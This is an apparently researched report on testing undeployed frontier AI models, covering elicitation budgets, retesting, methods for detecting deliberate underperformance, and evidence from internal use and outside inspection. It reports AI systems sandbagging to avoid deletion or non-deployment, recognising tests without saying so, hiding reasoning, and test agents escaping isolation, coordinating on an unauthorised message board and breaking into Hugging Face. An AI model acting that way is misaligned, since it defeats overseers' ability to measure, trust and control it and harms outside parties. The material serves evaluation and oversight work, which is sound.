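Overall, the modified model was weaker than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its High level. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area. The result is more convincing than an ordinary safety test because the people trying to make the model dangerous knew as much about training it as anyone. They acknowledged that they might have missed some capabilities because their scaffolding was simple and their training data was small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. An attacker might also do better by training the model on the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

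Fine-tuning is likely to add most when a model has had little relevant training. Gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so fine-tuning had less capability left to bring out. An undeployed model that has only been pretrained could gain far more from the same fine-tuning.

### Reading the failures

After each round, testers read the records of failed attempts to see what went wrong. Many of the problems Wallace and colleagues found had little to do with hacking. The model misunderstood how long its tools would wait before timing out, wrote commands in the wrong format, ignored hints and gave up on promising ideas too soon. Better instructions or small software fixes might solve some of these problems.

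Suppose a model fails 80 of 100 tasks, and the records show that a tool crashed during 30 of those failures. The tester should repair the tool and rerun those 30 tasks. If the model now passes 15 of them, its score rises from 20% to 35%, which means that nearly half of the tasks it could do had been counted as failures because of the broken tool. If the tester has no time to rerun the tasks, she should at least report how many failures involved a crash.

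A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the skill the test is supposed to measure. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on industrial equipment. When the first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, AISI noted that the model had got stuck among the network's ordinary office computers. It never reached the industrial equipment, so the result was not evidence that it couldn't attack such equipment.

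Reading records takes skilled people a long time, and they may keep finding excuses for a model that isn't good enough. Repairs can also fit the test too closely. If a tester adjusts the prompt until the model solves a particular set of 20 tasks, the final score on those tasks will be too high. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by using one set of challenges for training, another to decide when to stop, and a third for the final score.

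### Human attackers and the model's own behaviour

Testers can use the same elicitation procedure to establish an upper limit on what people could get a model to do (human-bounding elicitation) or on what the model might do by itself (generalization-bounding elicitation). Redwood Research argues that the procedure doesn't work equally well for both.

A team that stands in for human attackers has to do at least as well as those attackers would, but it doesn't need to find the best possible method.

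If a human team can't get a model to do something, other people probably can't either, but the model might still do it on its own. For example, a team might test whether a model can hide messages to another copy of itself in ordinary text. There are countless ways to do this, and the model may be good at one that no human would think of.

A developer therefore needs a different argument, and Redwood outlines one for each of two methods. The first method is to prompt a helpful-only model. The developer lists the reasons the model might perform below its ability in the test, such as reluctance to cause harm or a habit of imitating what a person would write, and then argues that helpful-only training has removed them. This is plausible for reluctance to cause harm. That reluctance would show up on dangerous requests of every kind, so training on a few of them should remove it. The argument is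 much weaker at ruling out underperformance on only the few tasks that matter most, so the developer needs other evidence against that.

The second method is to fine-tune the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. This works if whatever holds the model back in the test also holds it back during training, and if the training corrects it. Either condition can fail. For example, if a developer trains the model on five tasks and tests it on five others, the model may do badly on one of the test tasks for a reason peculiar to that task, which the training won't address.

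Training on human examples can also teach the model to work in a way that doesn't suit it. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so a model that learned to copy the experts might get worse. Reinforcement learning avoids this by letting the model find its own approach, but there may be too many possible approaches to search.

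Undeployed models raise both questions. A developer worried about theft needs the first kind of limit, which it can improve by hiring more and better testers. A developer that lets a model write code or run experiments also needs the second kind. More testers help less with that kind, and Redwood describes the effectiveness of elicitation as "a messy empirical question".

### Testing without a public

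After a release, customers do a great deal of elicitation for the developer by trying millions of prompts, and some of them publish what works. An undeployed model is tested only by its developer's staff and perhaps a few invited outsiders, who may not have long. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a member of the institute's staff says that testers often have only a short window before a release to learn as much as they can.

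The developer has some advantages over the public because it can use a helpful-only version, train the weights directly and spend more on each task than an ordinary customer would. It can also try methods that people discover on public models. But it may not use these advantages, since a company has less reason to spend heavily on testing a model it doesn't plan to sell. A test report on an undeployed model should therefore state its full budget, including tokens per attempt, number of attempts, staff time, tools and any fine-tuning, so that outsiders can judge whether a failure was due to the model or to inadequate testing.

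An undeployed model may also be unfinished. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, warns that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning, and it recommends comparing models at similar stages of development. Tests of an early version of Mythos Preview understated what the later version could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one score and found that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead of the earlier trend. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger, at about seven months ahead (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). Some people who thought that Anthropic had exaggerated the model's cyber capabilities were relying on results from the early version.

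When training stops partway, the developer should test the checkpoint, then give a copy a short round of the post-training that the finished model would have had and test that too. The second result will probably still understate what a thief could do with the files, but it is a much better guide than the first.

### When to retest a stored model

What people can do with a shelved model changes over time, even though its weights don't. OpenAI's team tested gpt-oss, for example, in the summer of 2025, a few months before AISI and Irregular found that new models could use far larger token budgets. Better scaffolding might now get more out of the older model too, and OpenAI can't take it back because anyone can download it. A developer with a stored model can still act if it retests the model and gets a bad result.

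Some events should lead to a new test whatever the date:

- The developer wants to give the model to more staff, connect it to new tools or use it for a new kind of work.
- Anyone trains it further, even briefly. AISI's results for the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview show that a model can become more capable without changing its name.
- A new technique greatly improves a similar model.
- Falling prices bring a larger elicitation budget within an attacker's reach.
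- The developer suspects that someone has copied the weights. A retest can't undo the theft, but it can show which defenders need a warning.

Methods also improve gradually, so the developer needs to retest on a regular schedule too. The model in the earlier example had a measured task horizon of 10 hours, a possible real horizon of 20 and a danger level of 40. If better methods lengthen the horizon of the same weights by 50% a year, the model could reach 40 hours in about 20 months, and a retest after one year would leave some time to react. If the first test had found 15 hours, the real figure could be 30, and the model could reach the danger level in about eight and a half months, before that retest.

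The 50% is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Ivanov found that open-weight models kept improving at a fixed pretraining loss, which suggests that the rate is well above zero, though part of that gain came from post-training that a thief might not be able to repeat. A developer can estimate the rate more directly by choosing a public model of about the same age as the stored one and testing it every few months with the latest methods. If the public model's score jumps, the developer should test the stored model.

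Retesting is cheap compared with training. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $10,000, plus staff time to set up the tests and read the results. A developer that doesn't want to spend this much on a model it never expects to use can delete the weights.

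## Detecting a model that underperforms on purpose

A model may still score low after testers remove its refusals, repair its tools and give it plenty of time. Usually this means the model can't do the task. But it may also be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, either on its own or because its developer arranged it.

### Failure, sandbagging and concealment

Suppose an undeployed model solves 12 of 100 hacking tasks. If it lacks the skill to solve more, its score should stay near 12 when testers change something unrelated to hacking, such as a note about what happens to models that do well. If the model is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, such changes can affect its score. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted.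 O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that the model worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

A developer can also arrange a low score, by instructing or training a model to hide what it can do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* compares this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions. If a model sandbags by itself, the developer can investigate, since it is misled by the result too and has the weights and training records. Sandbagging arranged by the developer calls for an outside investigator, but the developer controls everything she would need, including which copy of the model she gets to test.

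*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a paper from AISI and two other organisations, points out that a developer could cause hidden underperformance by mistake. For example, it might try to delete dangerous knowledge but only suppress it, or train a model to stop refusing openly and leave it doing poor work without saying so. Nobody intended the low score, but the skill is still in the weights.

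### The developer's motive

Companies usually want the models they sell to score well, because high scores attract customers. Launching a model also brings some duties regardless of its score, such as publishing a system card.

An undeployed model has no customers to attract with a high test score, and that score may be the only thing that triggers any duty for its developer. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, a low score would have avoided the halt to development required at the Critical level.

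Concealing a model's abilities is also risky, because staff who use it every day may notice that it is better than its test results, and the company could face legal trouble if one of them speaks out. A company that wants a low score can get one more easily by testing half-heartedly, so an outsider should check the elicitation budget before looking for active concealment.

### Hiding a known skill and trying to recover it

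Nobody knows the true ability of a suspect model, so a tester who finds nothing can't tell whether her method works. Researchers get around this by building model organisms, which are models they deliberately give the problem they want to study. An early example is the password-locked models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), which imitated a much weaker model unless given the password. Their score with the password showed their true ability, so the researchers could measure how much of it each method recovered without the password.

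On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each one-letter answer contains so little information. Reinforcement learning, which needs a way to recognize right answers but no demonstrations, recovered most of the skill at coding. It did poorly in mathematics when the locked model got almost nothing right, because there was hardly any success to reward.

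Hofstätter and colleagues later used circuit-breaking to build a second kind of model organism, whose hidden skill was harder to bring out. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the skill in both kinds, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the new kind, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

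A retest in November 2026 was less encouraging. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tried several methods on both kinds of model. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly afterwards. "Base" and "instruct" are two versions of the same Mistral model. Attention heads are the parts of a model that pass information between words.

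| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Random noise in the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Training adjustments to selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

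Full fine-tuning, the method with the best reputation, did much worse than simple prompting on the password-locked models. A likely reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues used multiple-choice benchmarks, on which the 2024 study had also needed far more examples. No method was best for all four models, which is a good reason not to rely on a single one. A tester who tried all five and kept the highest score for each model would have reached 58%, 52%, 61% and 39%.

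### Why random noise can raise a score

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test that needs no demonstrations. The tester adds small random numbers to the model's weights and checks whether its score goes up.

Adding random noise to an ordinary model's weights nearly always makes it worse, because training has carefully adjusted them. But a sandbagging model has both the skill and something that suppresses it, and noise damages both. If the suppression is more fragile, a moderate amount of noise breaks it while most of the skill survives, and the score rises. With more noise, the skill breaks down too, and the score falls again.

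Tice and colleagues tried about 100 noise levels, each with five sets of random numbers. They divided the best score by the score without noise to get an improvement ratio, so a model whose score rose from 20% to 35% would have a ratio of 1.75. Ordinary models had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14, or between 1.18 and 10.3 when prompted to underperform. Two password-locked models had ratios of 3.1 and 5.0.

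In one case, Mistral Large was instructed to do as well as possible. While looking through files for the test, it found a developer's note that it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. It then solved only two thirds of 30 simple problems. Two noisy versions of the model solved all 30, and the note no longer appeared in their written reasoning.

Adding noise doesn't help reveal a hidden skill when the skill is at least as fragile as whatever suppresses it. A long hacking attack can fail because of one wrong character, so noise strong enough to stop the sandbagging may ruin the attack too. Tice and colleagues expect that noise could have a weaker effect on harder tests for this reason.

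A ratio can also rise when there is no skill to recover. Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer wrongly, and it gets 5% on questions with four options. If noise makes its answers random, it will get about 25%, for a ratio of 5. The tester should therefore check that the noisy model does clearly better than guessing. She should also rerun the best version on fresh questions, because the best of about 500 noisy versions may have scored well partly by luck.

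Later results have been mixed. On models that AISI's researchers had trained to sandbag, Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.09 on the tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.04 where they performed well, a difference too small to be much use. The ratio was typically about 2 for models that had only been prompted to sandbag. Even with prompted models, Niyigaba and colleagues found that noise raised one model's average score on general knowledge from 27% to 56% but lowered another's from 47% to 46%. A large rise to well above guessing is strong evidence of a hidden skill, but the lack of a rise is very weak evidence against one.

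### The AISI auditing games

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues ran a more realistic exercise. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. "Cedar" did so on many kinds of task, and "Oak" did so only on hacking challenges. The other three were honest, though two had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. For comparison, it had a small model it knew to be honest.

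In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly: Oak, which was underperforming on purpose. It accused all three honest models and wrote that Cedar, the other model underperforming on purpose, was the only one fit for deployment. One of the honest models, Yew, was a copy of the small honest model with extra layers that did nothing. The team had expected a larger model to do better, so Yew's ordinary mistakes looked suspicious.

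In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. For each task it tried, the team fine-tuned the model on a single correct solution. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team correctly changed its verdict. It also correctly cleared one honest model but now wrongly cleared Oak, so two of its five final verdicts were right. The team had run out of time to train Oak on a hacking example. When the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's hacking score rose by about 35 percentage points.

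That would probably have exposed Oak, but the password raised its score by only 13 points. The training apparently added some ability as well as removing the sandbagging. The training also raised an honest model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, so a jump after training does not prove sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. They recommend that developers train a model on correct examples of each task in a test and use the higher score. This makes sense for a capability threshold, since someone who stole the model could run the same training. The examples have to come from the task itself. Neither training Oak on other tasks nor training it generally against refusals raised its hacking score.

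The developer may still need to know whether a model was sandbagging, especially if it plans to use the model to write code for its next one. Asking the model is unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models. An ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave false confessions on three of the questions and a smaller one on six, while three other ordinary models gave none.

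Wrong answers can help show that a model is underperforming on purpose. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses will get about 25 right, and will get 10 or fewer less than once in a thousand tests. A model that scores 10 has therefore almost certainly recognized many of the right answers and avoided them. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) examines whether a model favours certain answer positions when the tester shuffles the options, but warns against using this sign alone.

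### Evidence from a model's activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Testers often read them with a linear probe. To build the simplest kind, they run the model on two sets of text, such as honest and dishonest statements, and average the activations for each set. They subtract one average from the other to get a direction, then score new text by how far its activations lie along that direction.

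Deception probes were arguably the best method AISI's blue team used in the first phase. On many tests, Cedar's probe scores were clearly higher than the honest comparison model's. They were also higher than Cedar's own scores with the password, although the team couldn't know that at the time. But double negatives set off the probe on an honest model, and the probes didn't help with Oak. When Cedar played noughts and crosses, the probes indicated more deception in games it played correctly than in games where it blundered. The team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

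Niyigaba and colleagues looked for a more general sign of sandbagging by measuring how closely the activity of different attention heads moved together when they instructed a model to answer correctly and when they encouraged it to answer wrongly. In all four models they tested, groups of heads that normally worked together became less connected during sandbagging. Switching off the heads that had changed most recovered some of the lost performance and reduced accuracy on honest runs by at most 1.25 percentage points. They don't claim to have shown that the change in connections causes sandbagging. The sign may also be absent when a model underperforms for a reason other than its prompt.

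Activations can show that a model represents a piece of information, but not that the model can use it. Suppose a probe shows that a model has located a flaw in a web browser. To attack the browser, the model still has to write a program that exploits the flaw, get past other defences and recover from its own errors, and it may fail at any of these steps. A suspicious probe result is a good reason to fine-tune the model and test it again. If the model then writes a working attack, the tester has direct evidence of the ability.

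### Evaluation awareness

A model can sandbag selectively only if it can tell when it is being tested. Researchers call this ability "evaluation awareness" and measure it by asking the model, reading its reasoning or probing its activations. O'Brien cites AISI's early 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so anyone relying on the model to mention it would nearly always have missed it.

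Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap in six public models. They trained probes to distinguish test questions from ordinary conversations. Given one of each, the best probe for every model picked out the test question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the probe's score for a question hardly predicted whether the answer would show any. The probes may partly have detected the style of exam questions, since the tests and the conversations came from very different sources.

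Testers can also change what they tell a model about its situation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to produce a marker when it treats a prompt as a test. A line stating that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero, and worked better than altering the model's activations. A tester could therefore run the same tasks with and without such a line and compare the scores.

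A model can recognize a test without underperforming on it. Suppose a model can solve half of a set of 100 tasks, but it recognizes 80 of them as tests and deliberately fails all 80. It will still solve about 10 of the other 20. If its few successes are mostly on the tasks that look most like real work, the tester should suspect that it is underperforming on purpose.

The more likely a capable model is to sandbag, the weaker a low score is as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has such a skill, and its test misses the skill 5% of the time when the model isn't sandbagging. A low score then reduces the 20% to about 1%. If there is also a 30% chance that a model with the skill would sandbag successfully, a low score reduces it only to about 8%. If training on demonstrations would reveal the skill in nine out of ten such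 sandbagging models, and the score stays low after that training, the figure falls to about 2%. The 30% is a guess, and nobody has a good way to estimate it for a new model.

### Whether trained sandbaggers resemble natural ones

Nearly all this evidence comes from models that somebody trained or told to hide a skill, and a model that hides one by itself may behave differently. The 2024 study of password-locked models found some support for this worry. In very small models, a skill hidden from the start of training took two to four times as much data to recover as one hidden by later fine-tuning, although the researchers eventually recovered it. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model with its own reasons for sandbagging might adapt to attempts to stop it, for example by doing well during training and badly elsewhere. The noise results add to the worry, because a method that works on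 prompted models but barely works on trained ones may not work on models that sandbag by themselves.

Natural sandbagging could also be easier to catch. The red team trained Cedar to underperform without having to reason about it. A model without such training may need to work out when and how to underperform, and many current models do that in writing. Mistral Large, for example, wrote that it would give an incorrect answer to stay within the safe range. O'Brien notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning. This advantage may be smallest for the most advanced undeployed models, since the employees who spoke to Axios said those models sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning.

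Testers can use a harmless skill to check whether a model has a natural tendency to sandbag. *Propensities Please* (2026) gives a model ordinary data-analysis questions but tells it that they measure its ability to falsify research, and that high scorers will have that ability removed. A model that does worse on the questions with this claim than without it has shown that it will sandbag in some circumstances. That gives the developer a reason to distrust the model's existing low scores, though it doesn't prove that the model sandbagged on any particular test of a dangerous capability.

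Experiments on models trained to underperform are better at ruling methods out than at proving that they work. If a method can't find a skill the model is known to have, it can't be trusted to find an unknown one. Finding the known skill is only a minimum test, so a developer can't cite AISI's success with single demonstrations as proof that its own model has no hidden skills.

None of these methods helps if the developer hands over the wrong model. An outsider who suspects the developer of concealing capabilities has to confirm first that the weights she is testing are the ones its staff use every day.

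## What internal use, incidents and outside inspection reveal

Staff who use an undeployed model every day leave records of what it can do. Because these records come from ordinary work rather than a safety test, they can show that a test went wrong. Suppose a model solves only 12 of 100 hacking tasks in a test, but the company's security team relies on it to find flaws in the company's software. Either the test is much harder than the team's work, or the low score understates what the model can do.

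The records include finished work, usage logs, staff opinions, incident reports and internal benchmark scores. They cover only what somebody asked the model to do and what it did unprompted. If no employee ever asks it about biological weapons, years of records will contain nothing on the subject.

### Mathematics that outsiders can check

A finished piece of work is the most direct evidence a company is likely to have of what a model can do. A working program written by a model shows that it can write such a program, at least with the help it had. But a person may have supplied the key idea, the model may have needed a thousand attempts, or it may have copied the answer from its training data.

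Mathematics is unusual because outsiders can check the work without using the model. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The same model was behind OpenAI's claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a computer language that lets a program check every step.

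If the program accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean almost certainly follows from its assumptions. A person still has to confirm that the Lean version means the same thing as the theorem in the manuscript. Suppose a model produces a Lean proof that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous open problem, but the file mistakenly defines every odd number as prime. The statement is then trivial (100 is 1 + 99, for example), and the program will accept a proof of it. A mathematician can usually read the definitions much faster than she could check a long proof. She should also look for extra assumptions in the file.

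The remaining manuscripts are unverified until experts have read them. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. The release includes a result about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Estimates of the model's ability should start with the machine-checked results and add the others as experts confirm them.

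Even a correct proof doesn't show how often the model succeeds. If OpenAI tried 1,000 problems, 722 correct results would be a 72% success rate, but if it tried 100,000, the rate would be below 1%. Either would be a remarkable achievement, but a capability claim needs to include a success rate and a budget. To work those out, an outsider would need OpenAI's records of failed attempts, computing costs and human help.

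### Usage logs and lines of code

Logs record how much staff use a model, what they use it for and how often they have to step in. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes an August 2025 study in which Anthropic combined logs from its coding tool with 53 interviews and a survey of 132 of its engineers. Claude could complete more than 20 actions before a person had to intervene, up from 10 six months earlier (かわさき, *「仕事の6割でAI活用、生産性50％増」 Anthropicが自社エンジニアのAI利用実態を公開*). The obvious explanation is that the model had improved, but the engineers might also have given it easier tasks, or come to trust it and stopped interrupting. The company could check whether the model had improved by giving an old model and a new one the same sample of tasks from the logs.

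Counts of output are even harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if each line is as good as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled how much an Anthropic researcher gets done. He presents this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

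But research takes more than code. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and half on everything else, and every experiment needs a fixed amount of each. Even if a model wrote all her code instantly, she could run only twice as many experiments, so her code output could only double. An eightfold increase means that she is producing more code for each hour of other work. She may be writing programs for ideas she would once have skipped, or the model may use eight lines where she would have used two. In the 2025 study, engineers would not otherwise have attempted 27% of the tasks they did with Claude. A commenter on Kwa's note pointed out that a company might test more ideas in code and still find good ones about as often as before.

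### What staff say

Employees are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them, even though they know their own work better than any inspector does. In an experiment with the AI tools of early 2025, METR found that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use the tools, although they believed the tools were speeding them up. Models are far better now, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the developers' misjudgment is still a reason to be careful with surveys. A later survey of 349 technical workers, listed in METR's *Featured Research*, found that they typically thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR was sceptical that the effect was that large.

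In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to support its conclusion about automated research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and judged that it did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, the way it framed its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

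Staff accounts are more useful when they describe particular events. It is nearly impossible to check an employee's claim that a model makes them five times faster, but checking a claim that it found a particular flaw takes an afternoon if the employee provides the file. Employees also told Axios that some internal models hide their reasoning. An inspector with access to the logs could likewise ask them for examples and read those.

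### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely attackers, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A victim's records are valuable because the developer doesn't control them and they may contain the first sign of what an undeployed model has done.

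In an investigation published on 26 August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

A break-in at a real company, like the one at Hugging Face in July, is better evidence of hacking ability than a score on a simulated network, which is built to have a solution. After that break-in, OpenAI could not have argued that its agents were unable to break into a working business.

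The incident reveals much less about how capable any single agent was. Hundreds of agents took part, using a great deal of computing time, and a single copy of the same model might have made no progress. The systems they entered may have been less well defended than a bank's. One success also doesn't give a success rate, because investigators would need to count failed attempts too. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Their apparent aim helps predict when agents might do this again, but it doesn't affect whether they can.

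A clean incident record proves much less, because it could mean that the company's models are weak, that it isolates them well, or that its monitoring missed something.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

An inspector can also compare a company's models over time. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 key employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as figures on training compute, staff numbers, amounts of code and spending on AI agents. Anthropic refused a small number of requests for information it considered too sensitive. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) notes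 that METR neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

The most important of these models were code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October. Model 2 also appeared in Anthropic's August risk report.

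METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast new models' scores rose before and after October 2025. For an unreleased model, the date it became available to most Anthropic employees can stand in for a launch date. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

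The unreleased models made a difference to this result. thezvi points out that with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The newer internal models make it more likely that the change of pace is lasting. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic had yet to release.

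The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned blog post, the figure falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes every developer's models. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

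Most of the METR staff on the project concluded from this and other evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani describe one of METR's main caveats, that the gains may not extend to "messy" tasks that are hard to define and grade. METR also thought it might be underestimating the acceleration if some growth rates had risen again very recently.

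### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that the biggest factor was probably hiring. If the pace had doubled and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

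Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal emoji polls on Slack, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by the same amount.

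Suppose a researcher spends four days of a ten-day project on her own work and six waiting for computers to train a model. If AI makes her 12 times faster, her four days shrink to a third of a day and the project takes 6.3 days, so the company gets its result 1.6 times as fast. A twelvefold gain for each researcher and a doubling for the company could therefore both be true, although the polls are too crude to confirm this.

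### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

One of Anthropic's tests for automated research is whether AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress, so an estimate of 1.9 was likely to be disputed. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up progress considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also had access to the private version. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

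The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers the wrong impression. No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a company that privately thinks it may have doubled its pace should say so publicly. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

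Anthropic's next estimate was lower. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which was not enough to establish a doubling. Six weeks later, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the official report. After reading it alongside Anthropic's policy, she thought the company appeared to have crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

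Cotra's reading is reasonable. METR's best guess was a doubling, and the policy requires only that automation be a plausible cause, so the uncertainty about the 80% hardly matters. But the confidence interval starts at 1.5, some of METR's alternatives are close to 1, and the index mostly covers tasks that are easy to grade. On the public evidence, the odds that Anthropic had doubled its pace of progress look close to even, so no one can rule out a doubling or call it proven.

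Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying the policy, responded the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

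### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and could state where a redaction mattered. It also published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR admits that the redactions make readers rely on its judgement much more than they should.

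Outside inspection had gone better in the spring. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR could say that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

McCandlish defended the redactions. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive, and that explaining what drove the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

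The roadmap argument is a good reason not to publish a list of the methods that worked best, but a poor reason to keep the evidence from a regulator or a second group of reviewers who could read it in confidence. Thezvi thinks the United States Congress should see the full report and, if necessary, subpoena what Anthropic knows. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public when it made the redactions, so it had a strong commercial reason for secrecy. Outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions prevent a dangerous race rather than protect Anthropic's business.

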